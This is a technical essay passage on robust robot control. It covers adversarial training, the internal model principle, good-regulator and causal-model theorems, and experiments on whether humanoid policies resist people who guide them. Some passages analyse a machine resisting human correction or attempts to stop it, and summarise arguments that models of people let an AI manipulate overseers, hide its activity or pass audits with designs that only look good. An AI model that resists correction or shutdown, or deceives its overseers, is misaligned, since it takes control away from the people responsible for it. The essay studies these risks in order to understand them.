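The adversary earns reward only when the robot does badly, so the policy gets little or no practice with outside forces that are meant to help, such as human corrections. Random pushes are not hostile, but their direction is unrelated to what the robot should be doing. Treating a push as information about the task would not increase the policy's reward in either case.

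### Modeling errors as extra forces

Pinto and colleagues had more in mind than shoves. They argue that a difference between the simulator and the real world can count as an extra force. The sliding arm shows how. Suppose its real bearings resist with 60 N for every meter per second, while the simulation assumes 40. The real arm obeys

2ẍ + 60ẋ = u + F

which is the same equation as

2ẍ + 40ẋ = u + (F − 20ẋ)

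The arm therefore moves as the simulated arm would if a hand dragged on it with 20 N for every meter per second of speed. An adversary that observes the arm's speed can apply that drag in simulation. A policy that learns to handle the drag can then handle the friction in the bearings without being given any information about friction.

Pinto and colleagues tested the idea by training policies at one mass and one friction coefficient and running them at others. Reward fell less for the adversarially trained policies, and these policies also did better for most combinations when mass and friction varied together.

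The equivalence works in both directions, so a policy that has learned to overcome unexpected friction has also practiced overcoming a person who holds it back.

### Adversaries that share the controls

Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the same controls as the robot, which they compared to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred separate forces because these let the adversary attack the robot's weak points. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) developed two versions of the shared-control approach in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. Let a be the policy's action, b the adversary's, and α a number between 0 and 1.

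- **Replacement:** the robot executes a with probability 1 − α, and b with probability α.
- **Blending:** the robot always executes (1 − α)a + αb.

In both versions, the policy maximizes its reward against the worst b the adversary can pick. Suppose α = 0.1, the policy commands a torque of 10, and the adversary commands −10. Blending gives the motor 8 at every step, while replacement usually gives it 10 but gives it −10 about one step in ten, which also averages 8. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push, and blending to a constant interfering force or to a robot that is heavier than expected.

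Replacement also models an override. The policy can do nothing during a step that the adversary controls, so it has to prepare beforehand and recover afterwards, for instance by staying far enough from a ledge that one bad command cannot send it over. Because α is constant, no action makes a takeover less likely. The policy is trained against an adversary that takes over to do as much damage as possible, whereas a driving instructor takes over to prevent damage.

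Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on the hopper and then tried them on other simulated bodies. In most cases, both beat ordinary training, with and without disturbances. On the balanced pole, however, the replacement version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because an adversary with enough control can make balancing impossible, leaving the policy little to learn from. They also acknowledge that the method does not cover every kind of worst case, because the adversary can act only through the robot's own actions.

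### Keeping the adversary in check

An overly powerful adversary is a general problem in minimax training. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, give the example of a helicopter controller. If the adversary can set physical parameters to impossible values, the controller gives up performance in real flight to do better in conditions it will never meet. Their method trains a group of adversaries and maximizes the average reward against the k most harmful of them, so a single unrealistic adversary has less influence.

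Lee and Lee restrain the adversary through the objective itself. Their cost-to-disturbance ratio is

J = E [ Σ γᵏ c_{k+1} ] / E [ Σ γᵏ ‖w_k‖² ]

where c is the cost at each step, w the adversary's force, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The controller's training lowers the ratio and the adversary's raises it. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so larger forces pay only if they more than quadruple the cost. While a pole is nearly upright and its cost is quadratic, doubling the force roughly quadruples the cost, and the adversary gains little from sheer strength. It has to find a better moment or direction, or a push that does disproportionate damage by knocking the pole over.

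The ratio is modeled on the H-infinity measure but lacks its formal guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Lee and Lee tested it in simulation on a cart carrying either a single pole or a two-link pole, with twenty training runs per method. For the evaluation, they removed the adversaries and either pushed sideways on the pole with a constant force, much as a person might lean on it, or changed the masses. The table gives average costs for the single pole, where lower is better. The force of 6, in the simulator's units, is well outside the range of ±2.5 that the trained adversaries could use.

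| Training method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Randomized masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Robust adversarial (Pinto and colleagues) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Action replacement | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action blending | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

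Ordinary training did about as well against the push as any other method. Randomizing the masses gave the lowest cost when the masses changed and the highest under the push. Training against Pinto and colleagues' adversary, which applies forces, did not protect against the worst masses. A mass error may be equivalent to some force, but this training helps only if the adversary happens to apply that force. On this task, Lee and Lee's own method did not differ statistically significantly from the best alternative.

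The two-link pole was a harder test because a fall ended the attempt and added a penalty. Under a constant force of 4, the ratio method clearly beat five rival methods. Its cost was 2.63, against 5.13 for the best rival, and the pole fell in 8 percent of attempts, against 54 to 100 percent with the rivals. At a force of 6, just beyond the adversary's training range of ±5, the ratio method's lead was marginal and the pole fell in 78 percent of its attempts.

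Lee and Lee also tested whether the two-link controller needed an adversary by training one with a random force at every step. Among the alternatives to the ratio method, this had the lowest cost for forces up to 2. At a force of 2, however, its cost was still about four times that of the ratio method, which uses a restrained adversary (2.54 against 0.62).

### Inferring a load from the joints

A policy without memory, which receives only the sliding arm's current position and velocity, can't hold the arm on its target both with and without a steady push. The motor must supply 0 N when nobody is touching the arm and 20 N when someone is pushing, but the arm is at rest in the same place in both cases, so the policy gives the same command. The integrator solved this by accumulating past error, and a learned policy can use a record of the arm's recent movements.

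Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, made this work on a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. They first trained a walking policy in simulation with access to 17 physical quantities, including the payload, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. One network compressed these into eight numbers for the policy. They then trained a second network to reproduce the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. On the real robot, the policy gets its eight numbers from the second network alone. This works because the load and the ground affect how a joint's movement differs from its command.

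The robot carried payloads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate. With the second network switched off, the robot rarely fell but could not walk forward carrying more than 8 kg. Kumar and colleagues also tried estimating the physical quantities directly, but that version succeeded 56.5 percent of the time in simulation, compared with 73.5 percent for the eight-number version. They point out that there is no need to distinguish two quantities that affect the robot identically, as long as the resulting action is right.

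*Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that estimates, in newtons, the force on the body of a Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, without a force sensor. The policy outputs a desired angle for each joint, and a spring-like controller turns the gap between the desired and actual angles into torque, at 30 N m per radian. The gap therefore indicates the load. If a load requires 3 N m more from a knee, the knee comes to rest another 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, from its desired angle.

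In practice the legs are moving and several joints share the load, so a neural network estimates the force. It receives ten successive observations covering 0.18 seconds, which include joint angles, joint velocities and previous commands. Wang and colleagues trained it together with the walking policy, using the code released by Rudin and colleagues. The simulation applied a steady force of up to 70 N to the robots in a random direction, which changed every 11 seconds, as well as occasional sudden pushes. Since the true force is available in simulation, training can correct the network's estimate.

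When the researchers put a 5 kg dumbbell on the real robot, the force estimate settled at 45.9 N, close to the dumbbell's weight of 49 N. This took about a second because the robot's body had to settle under the load. Horizontal pulls of 41 and 45 N on a spring scale gave estimates of 39.7 and 50.1 N. The robot was standing still in these tests. Wang and colleagues do not claim that every force has a unique effect on the joints.

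The force estimate helps the robot withstand a force. In simulation, a policy with the estimate stayed upright for 30 seconds in 94.6 percent of attempts under steady forces of 60 or 80 N, compared with 68.3 percent for a policy that trained on the same forces but saw only the current observation. The gap was widest when a robot told to stand still was pushed sideways with 60 N, where survival rose from 44 to 100 percent. A third policy used the recent history but was not trained to estimate the force in newtons. It did better than the policy that saw only the current observation against sideways and vertical forces, but much worse against forces along the body. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

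Wang and colleagues then used the same estimate to let a person lead the robot on an elastic leash. If the estimated horizontal pull exceeds 10 N, a formula converts it into a walking command at 0.05 m/s per newton, so a forward pull of 20 N produces a command of 1 m/s. The robot followed the leash forward, through a half-turn and around tight curves. In the payload trials, the walking commands came from elsewhere, and the estimate only helped the robot carry them out. The researchers chose between these arrangements before each trial because the estimator does not distinguish a payload's force from a person's.

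*Feeling Through the Load* (2026) adds a training signal that encourages its estimator to distinguish a change in the payload's inertia from an outside interaction. This could help a robot distinguish a heavier box from a tug on the box, although the tug might still come from either a person or a door frame.

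## How much must a system know about what it cancels?

A force estimate that cannot distinguish a payload from a person can still help keep a robot on its feet, but rejecting a disturbance does take some information. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham made this requirement exact in 1976 with the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a lasting signal must contain a part that can reproduce the signal's pattern.

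### A model of the pattern

Francis and Wonham assumed that the plant and the controller are linear with constant coefficients, and that the disturbance comes from a separate linear system with no input, whose signals do not die away. The controller has to bring the error to exactly zero, even if the plant's parameters differ slightly from the designer's values. It can do this only if it feeds back the error and contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

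The sliding arm already has such a copy for steady pushes. A constant force F satisfies dF/dt = 0. The integrator stores the accumulated error z, which satisfies dz/dt = x, where x is the arm's distance from the target. When the arm is on target, x = 0, so dz/dt = 0, which is the same equation the force satisfies.

Against a slow push and pull (20 N at its peak, once every ten seconds), the integrator left a swing of 1.5 cm, because a stored value that stays constant can't match a force that keeps changing. This force obeys

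d²F/dt² = −ω²F

with ω = 0.63 radians per second. An engineer can replace the integrator with an oscillator tuned to the same frequency:

u = −400x − 400y, where d²y/dt² + ω²y = dx/dt

When the arm is still, the right-hand side of the second equation is zero and y keeps oscillating by itself. If the person starts pushing while the arm is at rest, the arm moves a little over 2 cm. After one full cycle, the motor counters the person's push and the arm stays within a millimeter of its target.

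The oscillator encodes only the disturbance's frequency, and feedback supplies the strength and timing. The controller would therefore resist an unbalanced wheel that turned once every ten seconds exactly as it resists the person. But the oscillator cancels only disturbances at that frequency. Against a steady push of 20 N, the arm now settles 5 cm off target, as it did with no integrator. If the person doubles the pace, the arm swings 3.7 cm. Cancelling both the steady push and the slow rhythm takes both an integrator and an oscillator.

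Robustness is part of the reason a controller needs an internal model. A designer who knew that the push would be exactly 20 N could have the motor add a fixed −20 N, with no integrator. But if the motor were 5 percent weaker than expected, the arm would rest 2.6 mm off target. A designer who can accept a small error doesn't need an internal model either, since a high enough gain will keep the error small if the loop stays stable.

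Wonham called the modeled environment a "convenient fiction". Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that it lets a designer specify exactly which disturbances the controller has to cancel. The oscillator's equation only has to generate the right class of forces, even if there is no actual spring or pendulum outside the arm.

Baltieri and colleagues also describe Hepburn and Wonham's later, more abstract version of the principle, which drops the linear equations. It assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without reacting to the plant. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers violate the second assumption. For example, a controller that holds a noisy plant within a margin of its target has to keep reacting. This version also assumes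 that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify in practice.

Both versions also assume an environment that receives no input from the plant or the controller. Wind and hills nearly satisfy this assumption, but a person correcting a robot does not, because the person pushes in response to what the robot does. The internal model principle covers such a person only while their pushes happen to follow a pattern that could have arisen without input from the robot.

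### Is every good regulator a model?

A better-known result seems to require much more knowledge. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". If that were so, a machine that successfully regulated its dealings with people would have to contain a model of people.

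Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the disturbance and then picks a response. The thermostat in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works this way, measuring random changes in the outside temperature. The regulator's goal is to minimize the entropy of the outcome, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. Suppose the push on the arm is −20, 0 or 20 N and the motor can apply any of the same three forces. The best regulator always applies the opposite force, which leaves a net force of zero. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators picks its response as a function of the disturbance, and they counted such a function as a model.

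Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He wrote that the paper's claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. For example, if the arm is bolted to its rail, every motor command gives the same outcome. A regulator that picks commands at random then does as well as any other, and the simplest regulator always picks the same command. By Conant and Ashby's standard, that constant response is a model of the pushes.

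Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement theorem that holds for every good regulator, not just the simplest. An observer first chooses which combined states of agent and environment count as success, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty regulating set, which the system never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer treats the set of all environment states that occur with it in the regulating set as what the agent believes. Virgo and colleagues proved that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings.

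This can be applied to the arm, with a controller that works in small time steps and a steady outside force F. Success means that the arm is at rest on the target. The observer can choose as the regulating set all situations in which the arm is at rest on the target and the stored error equals F/800. When the stored error is 0.025 m s, the observer can say that the controller believes a steady 20 N force is acting. This belief is consistent with either a hand or a hanging weight supplying the force.

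But the observer could also choose a smaller regulating set in which a person always supplies the force. The system also stays in this set as long as the person keeps pushing. The observer can then say that the controller believes *a person* is pushing with 20 N, even though the controller has not changed.

Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. The models they describe depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and some are trivial. A doorstop's internal state never changes, yet by their theorem an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the states it is supposed to be in. They contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with each clue. So being able to attribute a model of people to a controller is not evidence that it would treat a person differently from a weight. To treat them differently, the controller needs an internal state that changes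 depending on whether a person is there.

### Opposing a force without sensing its cause

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William Powers argued that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values, and that they can do this without sensing what causes the disturbances. This idea is now known as perceptual control theory. A driver perceives the car's position in its lane and turns the wheel to keep it there. The driver doesn't need to sense the crosswind, the slope of the road or a soft tire, because steering against the drift counters their combined effect.

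Powers liked to demonstrate the idea with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds a free end and tries to keep the knot over a dot, while a second person moves the other end around. The first person's hand soon mirrors the second's. The first person only has to watch the knot, and the same movements would work if a machine were pulling the other end.

This describes a feedback loop correctly, as the arm's equations show, but as a general account of behavior it has trouble with anticipation. Hugon, Massion and Wiesendanger (1982) studied people who held up a weight with one forearm. If an experimenter removes the weight, the forearm jerks upward. If the person lifts it off with the other hand, the supporting muscles relax just beforehand and the forearm barely moves. The load disappears in both cases, but the person can prepare only when they remove it themselves. A defender of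 Powers could assign the preparation to a higher control loop, but that loop would have the information about causes that the lower one works without.

Feedback acts only after an error appears. Information about causes is useful when that delay is harmful, or when the right response to the same force depends on its source.

### When robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result about what a robust agent must have learned. The agent makes a decision based on some observations and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment can then shift, changing how its variables behave. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't learn by trial and error on the new patients.

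Regret measures how much utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent has no regret under any shift in a very large class, its policies determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If it has small regret, they determine an approximation, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The result holds for almost all environments, however the agent was built or trained.

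The proof works by finding out where the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give an example with abstract variables, and its numbers also work for a pull on a robot. The robot chooses to follow the pull or to resist it. It earns 1 for following a correction or resisting a snag, and otherwise 0. When no supervisor is in the room, 70 percent of pulls are snags. Now mix two situations. With probability q the room has no supervisor, and with probability 1 − q every pull is a correction. The robot knows q but not which situation it is in. Its expected rewards are

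resist: 0.7q

follow: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

These are equal at q = 5/7. An outsider who sees the best choice switch there can infer the 70 percent. The robot's policy therefore contains that fact about people, wherever it is stored.

A robust arm may not need a model of people, even though people are among the causes of its error. The theorem applies only under domain dependence, which means that no single policy is best under every shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan note that without domain dependence, an agent can be robust with no causal model at all. An arm that has to stay on its target, and that can measure the outside force and cancel it in time, has the same best policy whoever is pushing.

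The table applies this condition to four kinds of change. The last column assumes the agent is close to optimal under every change in its row.

| What changes | Does the best action depend on people? | What the agent must learn about people |
|---|---|---|
| Masses and friction | No | Nothing |
| Who or what pushes, if the arm can cancel the force in time | No | Nothing |
| How often people push, if the robot must brace beforehand | Yes | When people tend to push |
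| How often pulls are corrections, if following corrections earns reward | Yes | How people's purposes relate to their pulls |

Training with randomized physics and random pushes mostly covers the first two rows, so it can produce a very robust walker without giving the walker any incentive to learn about people.

Richens and Everitt note that their theorem applies only to an agent that copes with shifts in all the environment's variables, which no real robot does, though they expect that a smaller range of shifts would still require part of the causal model. They also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its utility, which would exclude any robot that moves things. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this restriction and extended the approach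 to several agents and to sequences of decisions.

### Many goals instead of many environments

Some agents pursue many different goals in one fixed environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent must have learned to predict what its actions do. Their environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, and its probabilities stay the same over time. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent's success rate on every goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone with access to the policy can recover the probability P of each transition to within

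√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To do so, they give the agent an either-or goal, such as trying an action 50 times and having it work either at most 20 times or more than 20 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. They find out how often the action works by varying the number 20 and watching where the agent's choice switches.

For goals of 51 steps and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is within about 0.11 of the true value. For a transition with a true probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.021, more than twice the probability itself. The bound is therefore consistent with the agent having learned nothing about a rare event, and a person stepping in to correct a robot may well be one. Richens and colleagues note more generally that agents with limited goals or imperfect success need not learn improbable transitions.

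The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for such an agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. But in a test with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

The theorem covers people only if the state includes them. Even then, it requires the agent to make predictions but not to understand what causes what within a single moment. An agent could learn that a hand on the arm and a force on the arm occur together without learning which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

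Real robots observe only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extended this line of work to such agents by treating their decisions as bets. Suppose a robot senses the same pull on its arm in two situations. In one, its camera has just recorded someone taking hold of the arm, and the pull has an 80 percent chance of stopping if the arm gives way. In the other, a cable has caught, and the chance is only 20 percent. If the robot's memory is the same in both situations, it has to bet the same way in both. Averaged over the two, it will be right half the time instead of 80 percent of the time, a relative loss of 37.5 percent. An agent with a smaller loss on such bets must have a memory that distinguishes the two situations.

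If the robot never has to make this bet or an equivalent decision, it doesn't need to separate them. Nayebi makes the same point about the whole approach, that no theorem can guarantee an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. So robustness alone does not require a model of people, but an agent needs one when its tasks or changes in its circumstances make success depend on what people do or want.

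### Can a person get through by changing approach?

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Conant's co-author, had earlier worked out a limit on any regulator, the law of requisite variety. Variety here is the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

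If the person can push the arm with any whole number of newtons from −20 to 20, there are 41 possible disturbances. A motor that can also apply any of these forces can cancel every push, which leaves one outcome, a net force of zero. A motor with only three settings leaves at least 14 outcomes. Settings of −14, 0 and 14 N reach this minimum, with net forces from −6 to 7 N. The regulator also needs information that distinguishes the disturbances, because without it, it can't match its responses to them.

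By this measure, a steady push is easy to cancel. Once they have started, steady pushes differ from one another only in strength, and the integrator adjusts the motor's force to match.

A person who keeps changing their approach brings more variety. They can reverse the push every half-second, so that the integrator, which takes over a second to recover from each change, never finishes recovering. They can wedge something against the arm and wait for the motor to reach its limit. Or they can leave the arm alone and move the scale that its position sensor reads. If they slide the scale 5 cm to the left, the same controller that resisted their hand moves the arm 5 cm to the left and holds it there against pushes, with a measured error of zero.

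The law does not guarantee that the person wins, because a system can have plenty of variety without any information about people. An engineer might add a second position sensor to guard against faults, and that sensor would also reveal the shifted scale. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) suggests how far such protection extends. It describes a robot planner that prepares for a calibrated set of possible next states. This improved safety even when the uncertainty came from the planner's own learned model, but only as long as the actual next state was in the set, so a person can still surprise the robot by finding something outside it.

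A system can also learn to track changes in a person's approach without representing them as a person. Nayebi proved that if the environment switches between regimes, and the same observation calls for opposite bets in different regimes, then an agent with low regret must keep track of the current regime. Training a robot against people who alternate between shoving it and moving its sensor could produce this kind of memory. The robot would have learned something about how people intervene, though it might represent the two interventions only as unnamed states of the world.

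### Would ignorance of people make AI safer?

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued that researchers should put more effort into designing advanced AI that works without models of people. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, which is far more capable than a controller that holds an arm in place, and resistance to correction was only one of their concerns.

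They argue that passing an audit is better evidence that a design is good when the AI has no information about what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, like a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They also argue that a good psychological model of people makes it easier for an AI to manipulate them, hide activity from them or exploit their oversights, and that a bug in a system with such a model could do more harm.

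Ashby's law partly supports the argument about manipulation. A person trying to stop a machine can interfere with its arm, then its sensor, then its power supply. To keep running, the machine needs a response to each attempt, and a model that predicts the next one would help it prepare. Without such a model, it has to rely on defenses it has for other reasons.

However, keeping a system ignorant of people does not prevent the resistance that feedback produces, since the arm's integrator works without any information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant would presumably not object, since they did not propose that ignorance alone makes a machine easy to correct. But a system without a model of people needs some other way to recognize a correction.

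It is also uncertain whether a capable system would stay ignorant of people. Under the theorems on causal models and on memory, a system that performs well where people's behavior or purposes change the best action must have learned something about them. Theorem proving, one of Kumar and Garrabrant's examples of a task independent of people, might not require this, but running a warehouse full of workers would. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a transit system is for people to use and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. They also acknowledge that when people reject flawed designs and debug the system, the whole process drifts towards designs that pass inspection, though they expect this pressure to be weaker if the system itself has no model of people.

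Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive. It is strongest for systems with narrow technical tasks, which can do well without information about people and which people can stop through a channel the system cannot affect. Robots that work among people are where the case is weakest, because some of the information that could help a robot get around a person is also information it would need to recognize that the person is correcting it.

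## Do robust robot policies resist people who try to guide them?

Experiments with humanoid robots suggest that robust policies usually resist people who try to guide them, unless their training also rewards giving way. The clearest evidence comes from the CompliantBot study, in which Li and colleagues compared policies that differed only in the forces and rewards used in training.

### The same robot with three kinds of training

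The robot is a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 motorized joints. It has one of two tasks, either imitating a recorded human movement or walking at a commanded velocity. For each task, Li and colleagues trained three policies:

- an ordinary policy, with the usual reward for the task and no added forces
- a force-trained policy, with the same reward and added forces
- a yielding policy, with added forces and a reward for reducing them

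The added forces came from a virtual spring. At the start of each pull, the simulator picked a body part, such as a wrist or the torso, and fixed a point near it. The spring then pulled the body part towards that point with a force that increased with distance, up to a limit, so moving with the pull reduced the force. The force-trained policy could also have moved with the pull, but its training did not reward doing so.

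To test motion tracking, Li and colleagues pulled horizontally on one of seven places on the body between seconds 2 and 5 of a ten-second movement. They measured how far that part moved in the direction of the pull, compared with a run of the same policy without a pull. They did the same for the right wrist in the walking tests. The table gives the average displacement in centimeters.

| Test | Ordinary | Force-trained | Yielding |
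|---|---|---|---|
| Motion tracking, constant pulls of 5 and 10 N | 9.96 | 6.80 | 18.75 |
| Motion tracking, spring of 20 N/m | 2.54 | 1.57 | 10.25 |
| Motion tracking, spring of 50 N/m | 0.86 | 0.39 | 9.48 |
| Walking, constant pull of 5 N | 13.75 | 9.85 | 17.62 |
| Walking, constant pull of 10 N | 27.10 | 20.03 | 39.38 |
| Walking, spring of 20 N/m | 14.82 | 16.90 | 19.78 |

Under constant pulls in motion tracking, the force-trained policy moved about a third less than the ordinary one, and the yielding policy moved nearly twice as far. These figures average only two training runs per method, but the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.3 cm, much smaller than the 3.2 cm difference between the ordinary and force-trained policies. The walking figures are weaker evidence about the training methods because they come from repeated tests of one trained policy per method.

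Resisting the pulls did not help the robot stay on its feet. In motion tracking, the yielding policy completed 99.8 percent of the trials, and the other two policies completed about 97.5 percent. During one dance, the ordinary policy resisted a spring on the robot's wrist until the force grew too large and the robot fell. The yielding policy moved with the spring and kept dancing. A policy can therefore make a robot robust against falling without making it hard to move.

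### Why practice with forces increased resistance

Long pulls during training produce resistance in the same way as random pushes, because a motion-tracking reward falls as the robot strays from the recorded movement. Training repeatedly exposed the force-trained policy to such pulls, and the algorithm favored network changes that reduced the displacement.

Training procedures often add a harsher penalty by ending an attempt early if parts of the robot's body stray too far from the recording, as in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026). A policy that yields that far loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the attempt.

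In *SoftMimic*, Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) call stiff tracking a "strong local optimum". Making a stiff policy slightly softer immediately lowers its tracking reward, so trial and error may never reach a policy that yields well, even if the reward includes a bonus for yielding.

The ordinary task reward seems to produce some resistance by itself. Li and colleagues tested copies of their motion-tracking policies saved every 1,000 training updates. Both the ordinary and the force-trained policies tended to move less under a constant pull as training went on, and the force-trained policy ended up moving least.

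To produce the yielding policy, Li and colleagues changed what the robot earns during a pull:

r = (1 − w) r_task + 2w r_force + r_other

r_force = exp(−(|F_x| + |F_y| + |F_z|) / β)

Here F is the spring's force, β sets how sharply the reward falls as the force grows, and r_other covers things like smooth movement and joint limits. When nothing is pulling, w is 0 and the robot gets its usual reward. For a robot that should yield as much as it can, w is 1 during a pull, so the task reward is zero until the pull ends. During the pull, the robot therefore loses almost no reward by leaving its path, and gains reward by moving towards the spring's fixed point.

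### An exception when walking against a spring

In the last row of the table, the force-trained policy moved further than the ordinary one. The robot was walking forward at 0.5 m/s while a spring connected its right wrist to a fixed point, which was at first directly to the robot's side. The force-trained policy also bore a larger average load during the pull, 14.4 N, compared with 13.5 N for the ordinary policy and 10.3 N for the yielding one.

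This load depends on what the robot does. A robot that kept exactly to its commanded speed would walk 1.5 m during the three-second pull, which alone would stretch the spring enough to produce an average force of about 15 N. The force-trained policy probably kept closer to its commanded speed than the ordinary policy did, and if so, it resisted more in the direction of travel.

It is less clear why its wrist also moved further to the side. A backward pull on one wrist can turn the whole robot, which might have carried the wrist sideways. Whatever the cause, displacement in one direction doesn't fully measure resistance when the force depends on how the robot moves.

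### Evidence from other robots and tests

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran a similar comparison on a real G1. They trained two policies with the same reward and random pushes to the body, but trained only one with forces of up to 20 N on the hands. They then hung weights on the robot's right hand while it held a fixed pose. With 4 kg, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees under the policy without hand-force training and 6.6 degrees under the policy with it. The policy with hand-force training also held 5 and 6 kg, while the other could not hold steady beyond 4 kg. This was a single run per policy, but the effect is large, even though the training forces were at most about half the pull of the 4 kg weight.

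A force gauge shows more directly what a person would feel. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a handheld gauge to move a real G1 robot's arm by the wrist. The peak force was 24.59 N with an ordinary policy and 51.14 N with a policy trained against forces of up to 30 N on the robot's hands. With both policies, the torso tended to shift before the arm gave way, which often unbalanced the robot. With the researchers' own compliant policy, moving the arm took about 10 N.

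Lu and colleagues got the opposite order in simulation. They had the robot hold a hugging pose and pulled on it as a person trying to break free would. The force at the hand settled above 20 N for the ordinary policy, above 13 N for the force-trained one, and again near 10 N for their own. Force training evidently does not stiffen every part of a robot in every pose. The two tests differ in the robot's posture and in how the force acts on it, and either difference might account for the reversal.

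Training with larger forces does not always make a policy stiffer. In *CEER2*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted a stiff policy as a base for a more flexible controller, so they applied forces in training while leaving the reference motion unchanged. With training forces of up to 30 N, the robot's hands had a median stiffness of about 620 N/m, so a steady 20 N push would move a hand about 3 cm. Raising the limit to 60 N lowered the median stiffness to about 410 N/m and made the robot less accurate even when nothing was pushing it.

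Some trackers are much softer without being designed to yield. Luo and colleagues measured a median stiffness of about 190 N/m for SONIC, a general motion-tracking policy from another group, so the same 20 N push would move its hand about 10 cm. *ThorArena* (2026), a benchmark that applies outside forces to humanoid policies, likewise found that SONIC tends to keep its balance by giving way. The benchmark scores how accurately a policy keeps to its motion during the interaction, so giving way lowers SONIC's score.

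### Training robots to yield

*CHIP* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides recent work in this area into learning to resist disturbances and learning to comply with interactions. Its main example of learning to resist is FALCON, which gradually increases the forces on a humanoid's hands during training so that the robot can do jobs such as pulling a heavy cart. Learning to comply suits tasks such as wiping a board, handling something fragile or working alongside a person.

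The second approach lacks information about how people give way to a pull, because its motion recordings show people moving freely. *SoftMimic*, *GentleHumanoid* and *CHIP* supply this information in different ways.

Margolis and colleagues compute the yielding motions in advance. For each recording, they choose a stiffness and a force on one hand. A program then finds a whole-body posture that moves the hand by the force divided by the stiffness while keeping the feet in place and the robot balanced. The policy observes only the original recording and the desired stiffness but earns reward for matching the yielding version, so it has to infer the force from the movement of its joints.

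A single policy can then follow stiffness commands from 40 to 1,000 N/m. A 20 N pull should move the hand 50 cm at the softest setting and 2 cm at the stiffest. Margolis and colleagues also trained a policy with the same forces but rewarded it only for following the original recording. That policy had a fixed stiffness of roughly 500 to 550 N/m. This figure understates its stiffness, because the robot often shuffled its feet while holding its posture, and the measurement counted the shuffling as yielding. In unexpected collisions, the compliant policy at a low stiffness hit its surroundings with about half as much force. The study did not include a policy trained without forces, so it is unclear how much of the stiffness came from the forces and how much from the tracking reward.

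Lu and colleagues calculate the yielding motion during training instead. In their model, one spring pulls each shoulder, elbow and hand towards the recorded movement, and a second spring represents contact with the outside world. The second spring sometimes resists the robot, as a wall or another body would, and sometimes pulls the arm towards a different posture taken from recordings of people, to imitate someone guiding it. The policy earns reward for moving as the model does.

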